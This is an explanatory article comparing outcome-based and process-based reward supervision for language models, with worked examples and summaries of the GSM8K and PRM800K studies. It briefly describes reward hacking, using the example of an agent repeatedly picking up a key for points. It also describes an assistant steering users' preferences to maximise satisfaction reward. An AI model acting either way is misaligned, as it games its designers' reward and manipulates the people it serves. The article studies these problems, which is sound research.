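# Process-based and outcome-based rewards, and whether fine-grained AI feedback counts as process supervision

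## How rewards for steps differ from rewards for results

In reinforcement learning, an AI system acts, a person or program scores what it did, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Scoring only the final result, such as the answer to a mathematics problem or the end of a game, is called outcome supervision, and scoring the steps along the way is usually called process supervision. Results are often easy to check, but a model can reach a good result through bad reasoning or by a route its designers would have rejected, and a single score at the end is little help in finding the step that went wrong. Feedback on steps carries more information but takes more work, because someone has to judge every step. Much research has gone into reducing that work, often by having other AI models do the judging.

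### Policies, returns and updates

The model being trained is called the policy, a rule that picks the next action based on the current state. In a game, the state is the situation on the screen or board, and an action is a move. Xi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, apply these terms to a language model, where the state is the prompt plus the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). A trajectory is one full run of states and actions, which for a language model is one full written solution.

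A reward is a number that the policy can receive at any point of a trajectory. Training aims to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards from a given point onward, with later ones possibly shrunk:

G_t = r_t + γ r_(t+1) + γ² r_(t+2) + …

The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count, from not at all at γ = 0 to in full at γ = 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37 per cent of its size, as Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) calculate in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert writes that developers training language models from human feedback normally set γ to 1 because they want to improve the response as a whole.

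The link from reward to behaviour is a short formula. In policy-gradient methods, the family that made this kind of training popular for language models, each action a_t in state s_t contributes an update of this shape:

Δθ ∝ Ψ_t × ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t)

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, and π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the policy picks action a_t in state s_t. The gradient term is the direction of parameter change that makes the action more probable. Ψ_t scores how good the action was. A positive score makes the action more likely in future, and a negative score makes it less likely. Ψ_t can be the total reward of the trajectory, the return from step t, or the advantage, which is how much better the action did than the policy's average from that state. The update uses no other measure of the action's quality, so an unsound step with a positive Ψ_t still becomes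 more likely.

### When the only reward comes at the end

If a trajectory earns a single reward when it finishes, every action's Ψ_t comes from that reward. Working out which actions deserve credit for it is the credit assignment problem. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky, who asked how to divide the credit for a success among the many decisions behind it. They add that late and noisy feedback makes it hard to tell a lucky outcome from one caused by good decisions.

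Language models have made the problem larger. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens per problem on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Agents in one software-repair test averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Several common training methods give every token of a response the same advantage, which Zhang calls crude but workable for shorter trajectories. On long ones, dozens of correct actions get the same penalty as a single wrong tool call at turn 3.

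A sum small enough to check by hand shows the same thing. Suppose a model has to add 27, 15, 38 and 20, which total 100, and writes three lines.

| Line | Reward if only the answer counts | Reward if each line counts |
|---|---|---|
| 27 + 15 = 42 | 0 | +1 |
| 42 + 38 = 81 | 0 | −1 |
| 81 + 20 = 100 | +1 | −1 |

The second line is too high by 1 and the third is too low by 1, so the errors cancel. Someone who checks only the answer gives +1. Without discounting, the return is +1 at all three lines, so training makes all three more likely, including the two false ones. A wrong step in a solution with a right answer is called a trace error. If the model had instead written 42, then 80, then 99, checking only the answer would have penalized the whole solution for a mistake in its last line.

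Rewarding only results does less damage over many runs than a single run suggests, because errors rarely cancel. Over thousands of sums, a false line leads to a wrong answer far more often than a true line does, so its average return is lower. More generally, *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that if the training data cover the relevant states and actions well enough, learning from total rewards needs more data than learning from step rewards by at most a factor polynomial in the number of steps. The paper's method uses least squares to fit a reward to each step, so that the rewards along a trajectory add up to roughly the observed total, and then passes the fitted rewards to an ordinary learning algorithm.

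That is a real argument against assuming that final rewards are hopeless, but it assumes that the outcome reward equals the total of the step rewards. Jia and colleagues define process supervision as revealing the step rewards r_1, r_2 and so on one by one, and outcome supervision as revealing only their total. In the sum above, the marks for the lines add up to −1, but the answer earns +1. Step rewards fitted to answer checks would measure how much each line contributes to right answers, not whether the line is true. Checking whether the lines are true requires reading them.

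### The key and the door

Delay is a separate difficulty from cancelling errors, and a standard test for it is the Key-to-Door task of Hung and colleagues. An agent starts in a room with a key that gives no reward when picked up. It then spends a while collecting apples worth five points each, and finally reaches a door that opens only with the key and has a reward behind it. In the version in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (2021), opening the door gives a reward of +5. The agent needs the key to get this last reward, but picking it up appears to have no value at the time.

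If 450 steps separate the key from the door (thirty seconds at fifteen steps a second), then at γ = 0.99 the door's 5 points are multiplied by 0.99^450, or about 0.011, and add roughly 0.05 to the return at the key. An apple collected soon after the key adds almost 5. Setting γ to 1 restores the door's full value, but it also adds the full value of all the apples collected after the key, and random variation in that total can hide the difference that the key makes.

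Experiments show both effects. None of the standard agents that Hung and colleagues tried learned to pick up the key reliably. Only an agent that used its memory to pass value from the door back to the key did so. Simpler agents with γ = 1 could solve the task when the apple rewards varied little, but they got worse as the variation grew. In *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, a standard agent called IMPALA easily learned to collect the apples but did not learn to fetch the key consistently. *Look Back* (2026) still uses a simplified version of the task, on which one of the comparison methods scored 40.3 per cent, with a spread of 18.8.

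Suppose the designers also give 1 point for picking up the key. The reward was sparse, arriving once at the end of a long chain. It is now denser, meaning it arrives at more points along the way. (The apples also give dense rewards, but for something else.) Training no longer has to carry a signal back over 450 steps, but someone had to know in advance that the key matters. The designers have also given the agent a second thing to maximise. If it can drop the key and pick it up again for another point, six pickups earn more than the door. Collecting points this way would be reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers would not have wanted.

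Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known bugs of this sort to the form of the added reward. In their safe form, every state has a number called a potential, and the added reward is the change in potential when the agent moves from one state to another. If holding the key has potential 1 and not holding it has potential 0, picking it up adds 1 and dropping it subtracts 1, so (leaving discounting aside) repeating the two gains the agent nothing. Any other form of added reward may change which policy is best, unless the designers know more about the environment. So intermediate rewards can speed up learning without changing the goal, but only if they have the right form, which a reward that seems sensible at each step may lack.

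### Reward models and their labels

Training produces far more trajectories than people can read, so developers often collect a limited number of human judgments, train a second model to predict them, and use this reward model to score the rest. A 2022 study of grade-school mathematics compared two kinds of reward model, and its names for them are still used.

An outcome-supervised reward model (ORM) learns from one label per solution, which marks the final answer right or wrong. In the implementation that Lambert treats as standard, training copies this label onto every token of the solution, and the model learns to predict, at each token, the probability that the final answer will be right. A process-supervised reward model (PRM) learns from a label at the end of each step, typically correct, neutral or incorrect, and predicts that label from the problem and the steps so far. For the cancelling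 sum, the ORM's training data would label every token right, while the PRM's would label the three steps correct, incorrect and incorrect.

Like a process reward model (PRM), an outcome reward model (ORM) can score every step. At the line 42 + 38 = 81, the ORM's score estimates whether the solution will reach the right answer, whereas the PRM's score estimates whether the line is correct. The two models may have almost the same architecture and score the same points in the text, so one has to tell them apart by where their training labels came from rather than by how finely they score.

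Some judgments do not come as right or wrong at all. A judge, human or machine, may find it hard to give a summary of a news article a mark out of ten and easy to say which of two summaries is better. The usual way to turn such choices into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each item a score r and sets the probability that the judge prefers a to b at

P(a over b) = exp(r_a) / (exp(r_a) + exp(r_b))

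With scores of 2 for a and 1 for b, the probability that the judge chooses a is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Developers adjust the reward model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the judge's actual choice. Here the penalty is 0.31 if the judge chose a and 1.31 if the judge chose b. If the judge keeps choosing b, the adjustments will soon bring the two scores together and then reverse their order.

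Only the difference between scores enters the formula. Scores of 12 and 11 also give 0.73, so a score of 2 means that a response is better than one scored 1, not that it is good. This hardly matters when a whole response gets one score, since training can compare responses with each other. It can matter a lot when a policy collects such a score at every step. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the preferences, but it raises the total reward of a long trajectory more than that of a short one. Anyone who builds step rewards from preferences has to choose the zero point, because the judge's choices don't determine it.

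### Four questions for any method

Methods that give feedback before the end differ in more ways than the word "step" suggests. Four questions bring out the differences.

- What does the score attach to? It may be a line of reasoning, an action that the policy proposes, or the state that an action led to. In the key task, a scorer could approve the plan of walking towards the key, or could pay for the fact that the agent now holds it. The payment would also go to an agent that bumped into the key by accident.
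- Who gives the score? The scorer may be a person, a program that compares an answer with the known one, a reward model, or a general-purpose language model with instructions to act as judge. Scores or preferences from a model instead of a person go by the name AI feedback.
- Does the score use what happened afterwards? A teacher can mark 42 + 38 = 81 as false without reading on. One could instead let the model continue many times from that line and count how often it reaches 100. Such continuations are called rollouts, and most of them would presumably go on to 101, so the line would score badly here too, but for a different reason.
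- How far does training carry the score back? Take the marks +1, −1, −1 from the sum. If each line answers only for its own mark, training encourages the true first line. If γ is 1, the returns at the three lines are −1, −2 and −1, and the true line gets blamed for the two after it. Averaging over many attempts removes much of that blame when the first line had no part in the later errors. Still, a reward at every step does not by itself confine each step's responsibility to that step.

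The answers to these questions can combine in almost any way, and researchers have called several of the combinations "process supervision". *Graph Reasoning Paradigm* (2026) defines process rewards only by their timing, as feedback at each intermediate step. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) describes "process reward models" trained only on whether each final answer was correct, with no step labels. Because competing definitions emphasize different questions, the same training method can count as process supervision under one definition and outcome supervision under another.

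## Grade-school mathematics: the first direct comparison

The names ORM and PRM come from *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, a DeepMind study of school mathematics by Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022). They trained one language model in several ways, some with feedback on answers and some with feedback on steps, and counted the mistakes each version made. Most earlier comparisons had used algorithmic tasks such as sorting lists of numbers, where a program can supply the right steps. With problems in ordinary language, people had to read and judge the steps.

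The problems came from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the solver has to find the total (reprinted in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, 2022). Standard solutions take two to eight calculations. DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model got 41.5 per cent of the test problems wrong, even with five worked examples in its prompt and a majority vote over 96 attempts.

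*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) found that frontier models now answer about 95 per cent of the benchmark's questions correctly and that about 5 per cent of the questions contain errors, which leaves little room for improvement. The absolute error rates below are therefore out of date, and the differences between kinds of feedback matter more.

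### Two kinds of error

Final-answer error is the share of the 1,319 test problems that a model gets wrong. Every GSM8K answer is an integer, so a program can check it. Trace error is the share of correct-answer solutions with at least one wrong step. Uesato and colleagues distinguished the two for safety reasons, because a program that checks answers can reject wrong ones but can't detect bad reasoning behind a right one. For each of ten models, human raters read solutions to 200 problems that the model had answered correctly.

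Some trace errors are only garbled language. In a problem about a man who changes his face mask six times a day, one model correctly doubled 6 to get the total for two days, but gave as its reason that "there are 2 days in a day". In other cases, the correct answer doesn't follow from the reasoning. In one problem, Julia's boat takes on two litres of water for every ten feet she rows, and she rows 80 feet. The model's last line of reasoning gave 1.6 litres, but its final answer was 16, which is correct. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) calls jumps to a correct result without supporting reasoning "Miracle Steps".

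To produce labels for the PRM, annotators likewise read the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. The instructions defined such a step as one that contains incorrect information, or after which the solver could no longer reach the right solution "without undoing that step". Every step before the mark was labelled "correct", and every step from the mark onward "incorrect". Each label therefore describes the solution up to that point, so a sound step after a mistake still counts as incorrect. After discarding about a fifth of the data because annotators disagreed or problems were ambiguous, the researchers had 1,560 labelled solutions with 9,856 step labels.

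### Imitation and three training loops

Training began from one of two policies. The few-shot policy was the base model with the five worked examples in its prompt. The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) policy was the base model trained to reproduce the human-written solutions in GSM8K. Uesato and colleagues count SFT as process-based because the model learns from hundreds of tokens of human reasoning per problem, compared with one to four tokens for an answer. This is a broad use of the term, since SFT gives the model examples of good steps but no feedback on the steps it writes itself.

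From either starting point, the policy could improve through five rounds of expert iteration. Each round consisted of sampling many solutions, selecting the good ones and fine-tuning the policy on them. Three versions of expert iteration differed in how they selected the good solutions.

- The answer filter samples 96 complete solutions to a problem and keeps those with the right final answer (all of them for few-shot models, one at random for SFT models).
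- The ORM loop also samples 96 complete solutions, but keeps the one with the highest ORM score.
- The PRM loop samples 96 candidates for the first step only and keeps the one with the highest PRM score. It then samples 96 candidates for the next step, and continues in this way until a final answer appears or the solution reaches 15 steps.

Fine-tuning on a kept solution raises the log-probability of each of its steps. In the policy-gradient update, this corresponds to setting Ψ_t to 1 at every step of a kept solution and 0 at every step of a discarded one.

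The answer filter keeps a solution with running totals of 42, 81 and 100, even though it contains false lines, because the errors cancel and the final answer is correct. In the process reward model (PRM) loop, the PRM scores 42 + 38 = 81 and 42 + 38 = 80 as alternative second lines before a third is written, and a good PRM scores the correct one higher.

The PRM loop thus treats each step as a separate episode. A step enters the training data based on its score when it is chosen, and neither a correct final answer nor a later mistake changes that score. This amounts to setting γ to 0. In the ORM loop, a good first step enters the training data only if the rest of its solution also scores well.

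### Similar answers, different reasoning

At test time, each model again generated 96 solutions per problem. Without a reward model, the final answer was the most common one. With a reward model, each solution's vote counted in proportion to its reward-model score, and the model's output was the highest-scoring solution with the winning answer. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Training | Choice at test time | Final-answer error | Trace error (rater range) |
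|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot, answer filter | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 (7.9–31.7) |
| SFT only | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 (4.8–18.0) |
| SFT, answer filter | Majority vote | 20.2 | 12.1 (4.6–19.6) |
| Few-shot, answer filter | ORM | 16.6 | 12.4 (2.1–22.8) |
| SFT only | ORM | 14.8 | 4.4 (0.6–8.3) |
| SFT only | PRM | 14.1 | 3.5 (0.5–6.5) |
| SFT, answer filter | ORM | 14.2 | 3.7 (0.5–6.9) |
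| Few-shot, ORM loop | ORM | 13.8 | 5.5 (2.6–8.4) |
| SFT, ORM loop | ORM | 12.7 | 3.4 (0.0–6.8) |
| SFT, PRM loop | PRM | 12.9 | 3.8 (0.5–7.1) |

Final-answer error rates were similar. Without reward models, the few-shot model with the answer filter got 23.5 per cent wrong and the SFT model 22.3 per cent, a difference of about 16 problems in 1,319. With an ORM choosing among the solutions, the error rates were 16.6 and 14.8 per cent. Outcome feedback can therefore achieve similar final-answer accuracy with far less human labelling. Both comparisons are between outcome feedback and imitation, though, and neither tests the effect of scoring steps.

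The same two models differed more in their reasoning. Without a reward model, trace error was 19.8 per cent for the few-shot model and 11.4 per cent for the SFT model. With an ORM, it was 12.4 and 4.4 per cent. Training the few-shot model in the ORM loop instead of on filtered answers reduced its trace error from 12.4 to 5.5 per cent. The SFT model with the PRM loop reached 3.8 per cent. Uesato and colleagues conclude that a model will make few trace errors only if its training includes feedback on the process, or a reward model that imitates such feedback.

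The model at 3.8 also started from human-written solutions, so the drop in trace error from 12.4 to 5.5 to 3.8 can't be credited to process feedback alone. From the same start, the ORM loop reached 3.4, and even the answer filter reached 3.7 once an ORM chose among the solutions. (The paper's introduction gives 12.4 as the best trace error of any model trained directly on final answers, but its table contradicts this.) The study therefore gives no reason to think that a PRM makes a better reward than an ORM. It gives stronger evidence for starting from human-written solutions and for using a reward model to choose among samples.

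Filtering by answers leaves many bad steps behind because unsound reasoning can still end in a right answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a related training method, in which only answers are rewarded. It proves that this method makes sound reasoning more likely on average if α, the probability that sound reasoning ends in a right answer, is greater than β, the same probability for unsound reasoning. A filter that keeps only right answers multiplies the odds of sound reasoning by α/β. If α is 0.9, β is 0.1 and a model reasons soundly half the time, 90 per cent of the solutions kept are sound.

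But β depends on the kind of mistake. A solution with correct arithmetic but a muddled sentence, like the two days in a day, ends in the right answer about as often as a clean solution. For such mistakes α/β is close to 1, and the filter hardly works against them.

There is later evidence that starting from good examples helps. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) rewarded a smaller model for final answers on 40 reasoning tasks and measured how much its answers depended on its written reasoning. On 19 of the tasks, this dependence fell during training. A little fine-tuning on good reasoning beforehand raised the dependence substantially, much as SFT lowered trace error in the DeepMind experiments.

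### How far the raters agreed

The ranges in the table are wide. The lower end counts only solutions that both raters marked as flawed, the upper end counts those that either rater marked, and the main figure averages over the raters. Counting only mistakes that both raters saw, the few-shot model's error rate rose slightly, from 2.1 to 2.6 per cent, when it moved from the answer filter to the ORM loop. The entire improvement from 12.4 to 5.5 per cent therefore comes from solutions that one rater failed and the other passed. Single raters may well have caught real mistakes that the other missed, but this is weak evidence for one of the paper's main findings.

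The gap between imitation and the answer filter without a reward model is better supported than the difference between 3.4 and 3.8 per cent. The gap appears at both ends of the range (7.9 against 4.8 and 31.7 against 18.0), while the difference is less than one solution in 200.

Raters agreed 87 per cent of the time on whether a whole solution was free of mistakes, but Cohen's kappa, a measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34. Most solutions had no mistakes, so two raters who passed nearly everything would have agreed about 80 per cent of the time by chance. In the training data, where the task was to find the first mistake, kappa was 0.915. Uesato and colleagues say the difference arises because a solution with a wrong answer usually contains a clear mistake, while flaws behind a right answer can be subtle. They print five randomly chosen "trace errors"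 and say that one is a correct solution that an annotator had failed because of a blank line before the answer.

### What the ORM had learned

The ORM was trained only on outcome labels, but its predictions agreed more often with human labels of individual steps, which makes the two kinds of reward model less distinct. The researchers compared its predictions with both kinds of label on 162 solutions, containing 913 steps, for which they had carefully checked human step labels. Averaged over all steps, the predictions agreed with the step labels 85 per cent of the time and with the outcome labels 77 per cent of the time.

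The way the labels work partly explains this. Suppose a six-step solution goes wrong only in its last step. All six outcome labels are "incorrect", but only the last step label is. The mistake can't be predicted from the first five steps, so a well-trained ORM predicts success at each of them. Those predictions match the human step labels but contradict the ORM's own training labels. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) calls such a score on a partial solution a value.

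Foresight can't be the whole explanation, because Uesato and colleagues found the same pattern on the last step alone, where there are no later steps to predict. The two sets of labels differ there only when the answer is right and the reasoning wrong, which probably happened in few of the 162 solutions. The researchers suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the ORM than working out the final answer internally to check it. For example, a reward model has to solve the whole problem to reject a total of 74 clips for Natalia without reading the working, but it needs only one division to reject 48/2 = 26.

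The trace errors also suggest that the ORM recognised more than right answers. Letting it choose among the SFT model's solutions cut trace error from 11.4 to 4.4 per cent. Trace error is measured only on solutions with right answers, so a reward model that recognised nothing else could not have lowered it by much.

### Whether it holds on harder tasks

Uesato and colleagues warn that the finding may be specific to this kind of problem, since wrong steps in grade-school arithmetic seldom lead to right answers. They also tested their models on pre-algebra problems from a harder collection, but reported only final-answer errors. The models got 63 to 68 per cent of the answers wrong, regardless of how they were trained.

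In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) later had experts look for wrong steps in solutions from a range of newer models that reached the right answer. The experts found wrong steps in 3.5 per cent of these solutions for GSM8K problems, 18.8 per cent for the competition problems of the MATH dataset, and 32.2 and 51.8 per cent for two sets that include Olympiad problems. *FAPO* (2025) reports a share of 20 to 40 per cent across various models. On the hardest set, about half of the solutions that would be labelled "correct" in an ORM's training data contain a mistake.

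Outcome-trained scorers get worse at judging steps as problems get harder. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) retrained two earlier kinds of these scorers on a newer model and tested how well they could find the first wrong step or confirm that there was none. The larger versions scored 63.6 and 56.8 out of 100 on GSM8K problems, but 34.8 and 34.0 on the hardest set.

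Their own method also trains on outcomes alone and does much better. The scorer writes out its reasoning about a solution, then gives a verdict on each step and on the outcome, and the reward depends only on the outcome verdict. After training on 3,200 solutions, the best version scored 80.0 on the hardest set. The written reasoning seems essential, because training another model in the same experiments raised its step score by 13.9 points with the reasoning and by 0.7 without it.

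Fan and colleagues also derive a lower bound for how much such reasoning must reveal about the steps:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R)

The left side is the information that the written reasoning Z carries about the true step labels Y, beyond R, which is what the scorer has extracted from the solution before it starts to reason. The right side is H(D | R), the uncertainty about the outcome D at that stage, minus two terms. The first, H_b(P_e), is small when the outcome verdicts are nearly always right. The second is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain even if one knew every step label. In mathematics this second term is usually small, because the steps largely settle the answer. An agent that uses tools, however, can fail by leaving something out, without any single step being clearly wrong. On agent tasks the method gained only 2.5 to 5.4 points.

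DeepMind's finding can also hold for much harder mathematics, but it isn't guaranteed to. One of the models that Fan and colleagues trained kept getting better at predicting outcomes while getting worse at judging steps.

### Why the two reward models are hard to compare

The researchers in the DeepMind study had only 1,560 labelled solutions for training the PRM, so they started from the ORM's parameters and adjusted them at one-twentieth of the usual learning rate. They had trained the ORM on 96 sampled solutions per problem, or roughly 680,000 in total if they used every problem in the training set. The PRM is therefore an ORM lightly adjusted with human labels, and it is unsurprising that the two perform alike.

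Besides using different labels, the PRM loop chooses single steps, while the other loop chooses whole solutions. At test time, choosing single steps raised final-answer error by about one percentage point with the PRM and three with the ORM. Often all 96 candidates for a step made the same mistake, which left no good step to choose. The PRM loop's search may therefore have offset some of the gain from its labels.

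The study did not run the PRM loop with a few-shot model, so it does not show what step scores can do without human-written solutions. The researchers also picked the best of the five training rounds by final-answer error on the test set, which probably makes all the trained loops look a little better than they were. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found a clear advantage for process supervision on harder problems and attributes the near-tie here to the small number of step labels.

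### The four questions

| | Answer filter | ORM loop | PRM loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the score attach to? | The final answer | The whole solution | A proposed step, given the steps before it |
| Who gives the score? | A program | A model trained on the program's verdicts | A model trained on the program's verdicts, then on human labels |
| Does it use what happened afterwards? | Yes | Yes, through the training labels | Partly |
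| How far back does training carry it? | To every step | To every step | No further than the step itself |

SFT has no column because nobody scores anything in it.

The PRM scores each step before the later steps exist, but outcomes still influenced its training. The annotators who labelled its training data could see the whole solution and a reference solution, and part of their task was to judge whether the right solution was still within reach. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that people who evaluate steps may judge them directly or rely on how the steps turned out. The PRM also inherited the ORM's parameters, which had been trained on outcome labels.

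The PRM loop differs clearly from the other two in the last row, and the paper describes a benefit of this difference that can't be tested on arithmetic problems. An assistant rewarded for its users' total satisfaction has an incentive to steer them towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. If users instead rate each action by itself, the assistant gets no reward for an action's effect on their later preferences. MONA, a later safety method, builds on this idea.

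## Competition mathematics: 800,000 human step labels

DeepMind's near-tie between the two kinds of reward model may have come from a shortage of step labels. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with about 80 times as many labels, a stronger base model and harder problems. The PRM was clearly better than the ORM at picking out correct solutions. The researchers used the PRM only to choose among finished solutions, never to train the model that wrote them.

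The problems came from MATH, a collection of 12,500 questions from the AMC 10, AMC 12, AIME and other mathematics competitions. It covers seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, at five levels of difficulty, according to LLM Stats' *MATH*. One problem is to find the value of 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°, which is 12. Vals AI's *MATH 500*, a results page from a company that tests language models, reprints an attempt that gave the answer 11. The table below shortens that attempt and adds the labels it would receive under OpenAI's rules.

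| Line | What the model wrote | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/cos²10° = 1/sin²80° | Positive |
| 2 | 1/sin²θ = 1 + cot²θ | Positive |
| 3 | So the sum is 3 + cot²20° + cot²40° + cot²80° | Positive |
| 4 | The three squares are about 7.547, 1.420 and 0.031, which add up to 8 | Negative |
| 5 | So the sum is 3 + 8 = 11 | None |

The total in line 4 is wrong, because the three numbers there add up to 9. The earlier lines are correct, and line 5 follows correctly from the wrong total.

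### Three labels, up to the first mistake

A positive label means a step is correct and reasonable, and a negative label means it is incorrect or unreasonable. A neutral label covers ambiguous steps, such as a subtly misleading statement or a poor suggestion that is still technically valid. Converting the angles above to radians would probably count as neutral, because it is correct but doesn't help. The neutral label let the researchers put off deciding how to treat such steps until test time, when they counted neutral steps as positive.

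The annotators could see the correct final answer but had no reference solution. Their labels make up PRM800K, a public dataset with about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To get that many problems, the researchers moved 4,500 of MATH's 5,000 test problems into the training set and tested their reward models on the other 500.

Line 5 has no label because annotation stopped at the first negative step. Lightman and colleagues chose this rule to keep the comparison with outcome supervision simple. If a solution is entirely correct, step labels and a final-answer check both show that every step is right. If it is wrong, both show that there is a mistake, but only the step labels show where the first one is. Labeling the steps after that mistake would have given the PRM a further advantage and made its lead harder to explain.

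The rule also means that outcome and step labels take similar human effort in harder fields, where nobody can look up the answer. Someone checking whether a proof is right has to read until they reach a mistake, so they find the first one anyway. This argument doesn't apply to MATH, because a program can check the answers there. Outcome labels therefore take almost no human effort, while step labels take a great deal.

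The argument about equal information has a weak point. As ProcessBench later showed, solutions to MATH problems fairly often contain trace errors, where the final answer is correct but a step is wrong. A final-answer check passes all of these solutions, while a careful annotator marks the mistake. A PRM could therefore do better just because fewer of its labels are false, even if knowing where the mistakes are didn't help.

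### From step scores to one score

The PRM scores steps, but to compare whole solutions the researchers needed a single number for each. They used the probability that every step is correct:

P(all steps correct) = p_1 × p_2 × … × p_T

Here p_t is the PRM's probability that step t is correct, and T is the number of steps. Suppose the PRM gives the five lines above probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.15 and 0.60. Their product is only about 0.08, because one low probability makes the whole product low, however high the others are. A second solution has the same first three lines but adds the squares correctly, and its last two lines get 0.90 and 0.95. Its product is about 0.77, so it ranks well above the first.

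Multiplying probabilities this way is valid only if each p_t is the probability that step t is correct given that all earlier steps are correct. Stopping at the first mistake happens to produce the right training data for this conditional probability, since every labelled step follows only acceptable steps.

Multiplying the step scores puts long solutions at a disadvantage. Ten steps at 0.98 each give 0.82, and twenty give 0.67, although the individual steps are no more doubtful. The researchers also tried using the lowest step score instead, which made little difference on MATH. Length may matter more elsewhere. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025), which compares reward models across many subjects, gives a theoretical argument, with some experimental support, that a PRM's risk of error grows with the length of the reasoning.

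The ORM needs no such rule, since its prediction at the final token serves as the score for the whole solution.

### Convincing wrong answers

Annotators' time was scarce, and labeling a solution with an obvious mistake does little to improve a reward model that can already detect it. The researchers therefore preferred to show annotators "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which the current best PRM scored highly but which ended in a wrong answer. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each of them. The attempt that ended in 11 might well qualify, because it uses correct identities and writes out every term of a sum but adds them incorrectly.

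In each of several rounds, the researchers retrained the process reward model (PRM) on the latest labels, generated many new solutions, and sent the most convincing wrong ones to the annotators. This is a form of active learning, in which the current model determines which examples people label next.

So final answers influenced which solutions the annotators were likely to see, although they did not determine the label on any step.

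### Picking one solution out of 1,860

Lightman and colleagues tested reward models with a method called best-of-N. A fixed model, the generator, writes N solutions to a problem. The researchers take the solution with the highest reward-model score, and a program checks its final answer. Both the generator and the large reward models started from the base version of GPT-4, which had not been trained on human feedback. GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading language model at the time. The baseline was majority voting, which needs no reward model.

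Lightman and colleagues report that, with 1,860 solutions per problem, the PRM solved 78.2 per cent of the 500 test problems, the ORM 72.4 per cent and majority voting 69.6 per cent. They then ran the same three methods, with 100 solutions per question, on exams too recent to have been in GPT-4's training data. Three of these were Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American pupils take for university credit. The table gives the percentage of problems each method solved.

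| Test | Problems | PRM | ORM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 500 | 78.2 | 72.4 | 69.6 |
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7 | 68.9 | 80.0 |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0 | 68.9 | 71.7 |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7 | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2 | 49.1 | 32.8 |
| All exams | 234 | 72.9 | 63.8 | 61.3 |

(The paper's text speaks of 224 exam questions, but the four exams in its table add up to 234.)

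On MATH, the PRM's lead over the ORM is 29 problems out of 500. The PRM led at every value of N, and its lead grew as N increased. More solutions give a reward model more chances to select a correct one, but also more chances to overrate a wrong one. The growing lead suggests that the PRM was less prone to this error, which matters whenever a policy searches for high scores from a reward model.

On all three AP exams, choosing answers by the ORM's scores did worse than majority voting, which uses no reward model. The ORM's total was slightly higher than majority voting's only because of the AMC questions, which resemble its training problems. The PRM beat majority voting on every exam, including chemistry and physics, for which it had no step labels. The exams are small, and the PRM's 9.1-point lead over the ORM is about 21 questions, but the results fit the idea that a model trained on steps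 learns something more general about sound reasoning.

Lightman and colleagues explain the PRM's lead with the credit assignment problem. An ORM is trained on labels that mark a solution as wrong without showing where the mistake is, so it has to infer the location. Most solutions to hard problems contain a mistake, so one more "wrong" label adds little information. If nine solutions in ten fail, that label carries about 0.15 bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. Identifying which of ten steps contains the first mistake can add up to 3.3 bits. Step labels had less to add on GSM8K, where the problems are easy and fewer solutions fail.

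These percentages are now only of historical interest. Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark*, which uses the 500 problems that Lightman and colleagues set aside, lists a score of 99.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5. Vals AI has stopped running its version on new models because their scores are now too similar to tell them apart.

### A fairer comparison, with labels from a model

The large PRM and the large ORM learned from different data. The PRM was trained on a selected set of solutions in which wrong answers were heavily over-represented. The ORM was trained on 100 random solutions per problem, a set more than ten times as large, with no overlap with PRM800K. Training the ORM on the PRM's solutions would also have been a poor test, because so many of them were wrong, and adding them to the random solutions did not improve the ORM. The researchers describe each model as their best attempt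 with its kind of supervision, but the gap between the models could still reflect the choice of solutions as well as the kind of label.

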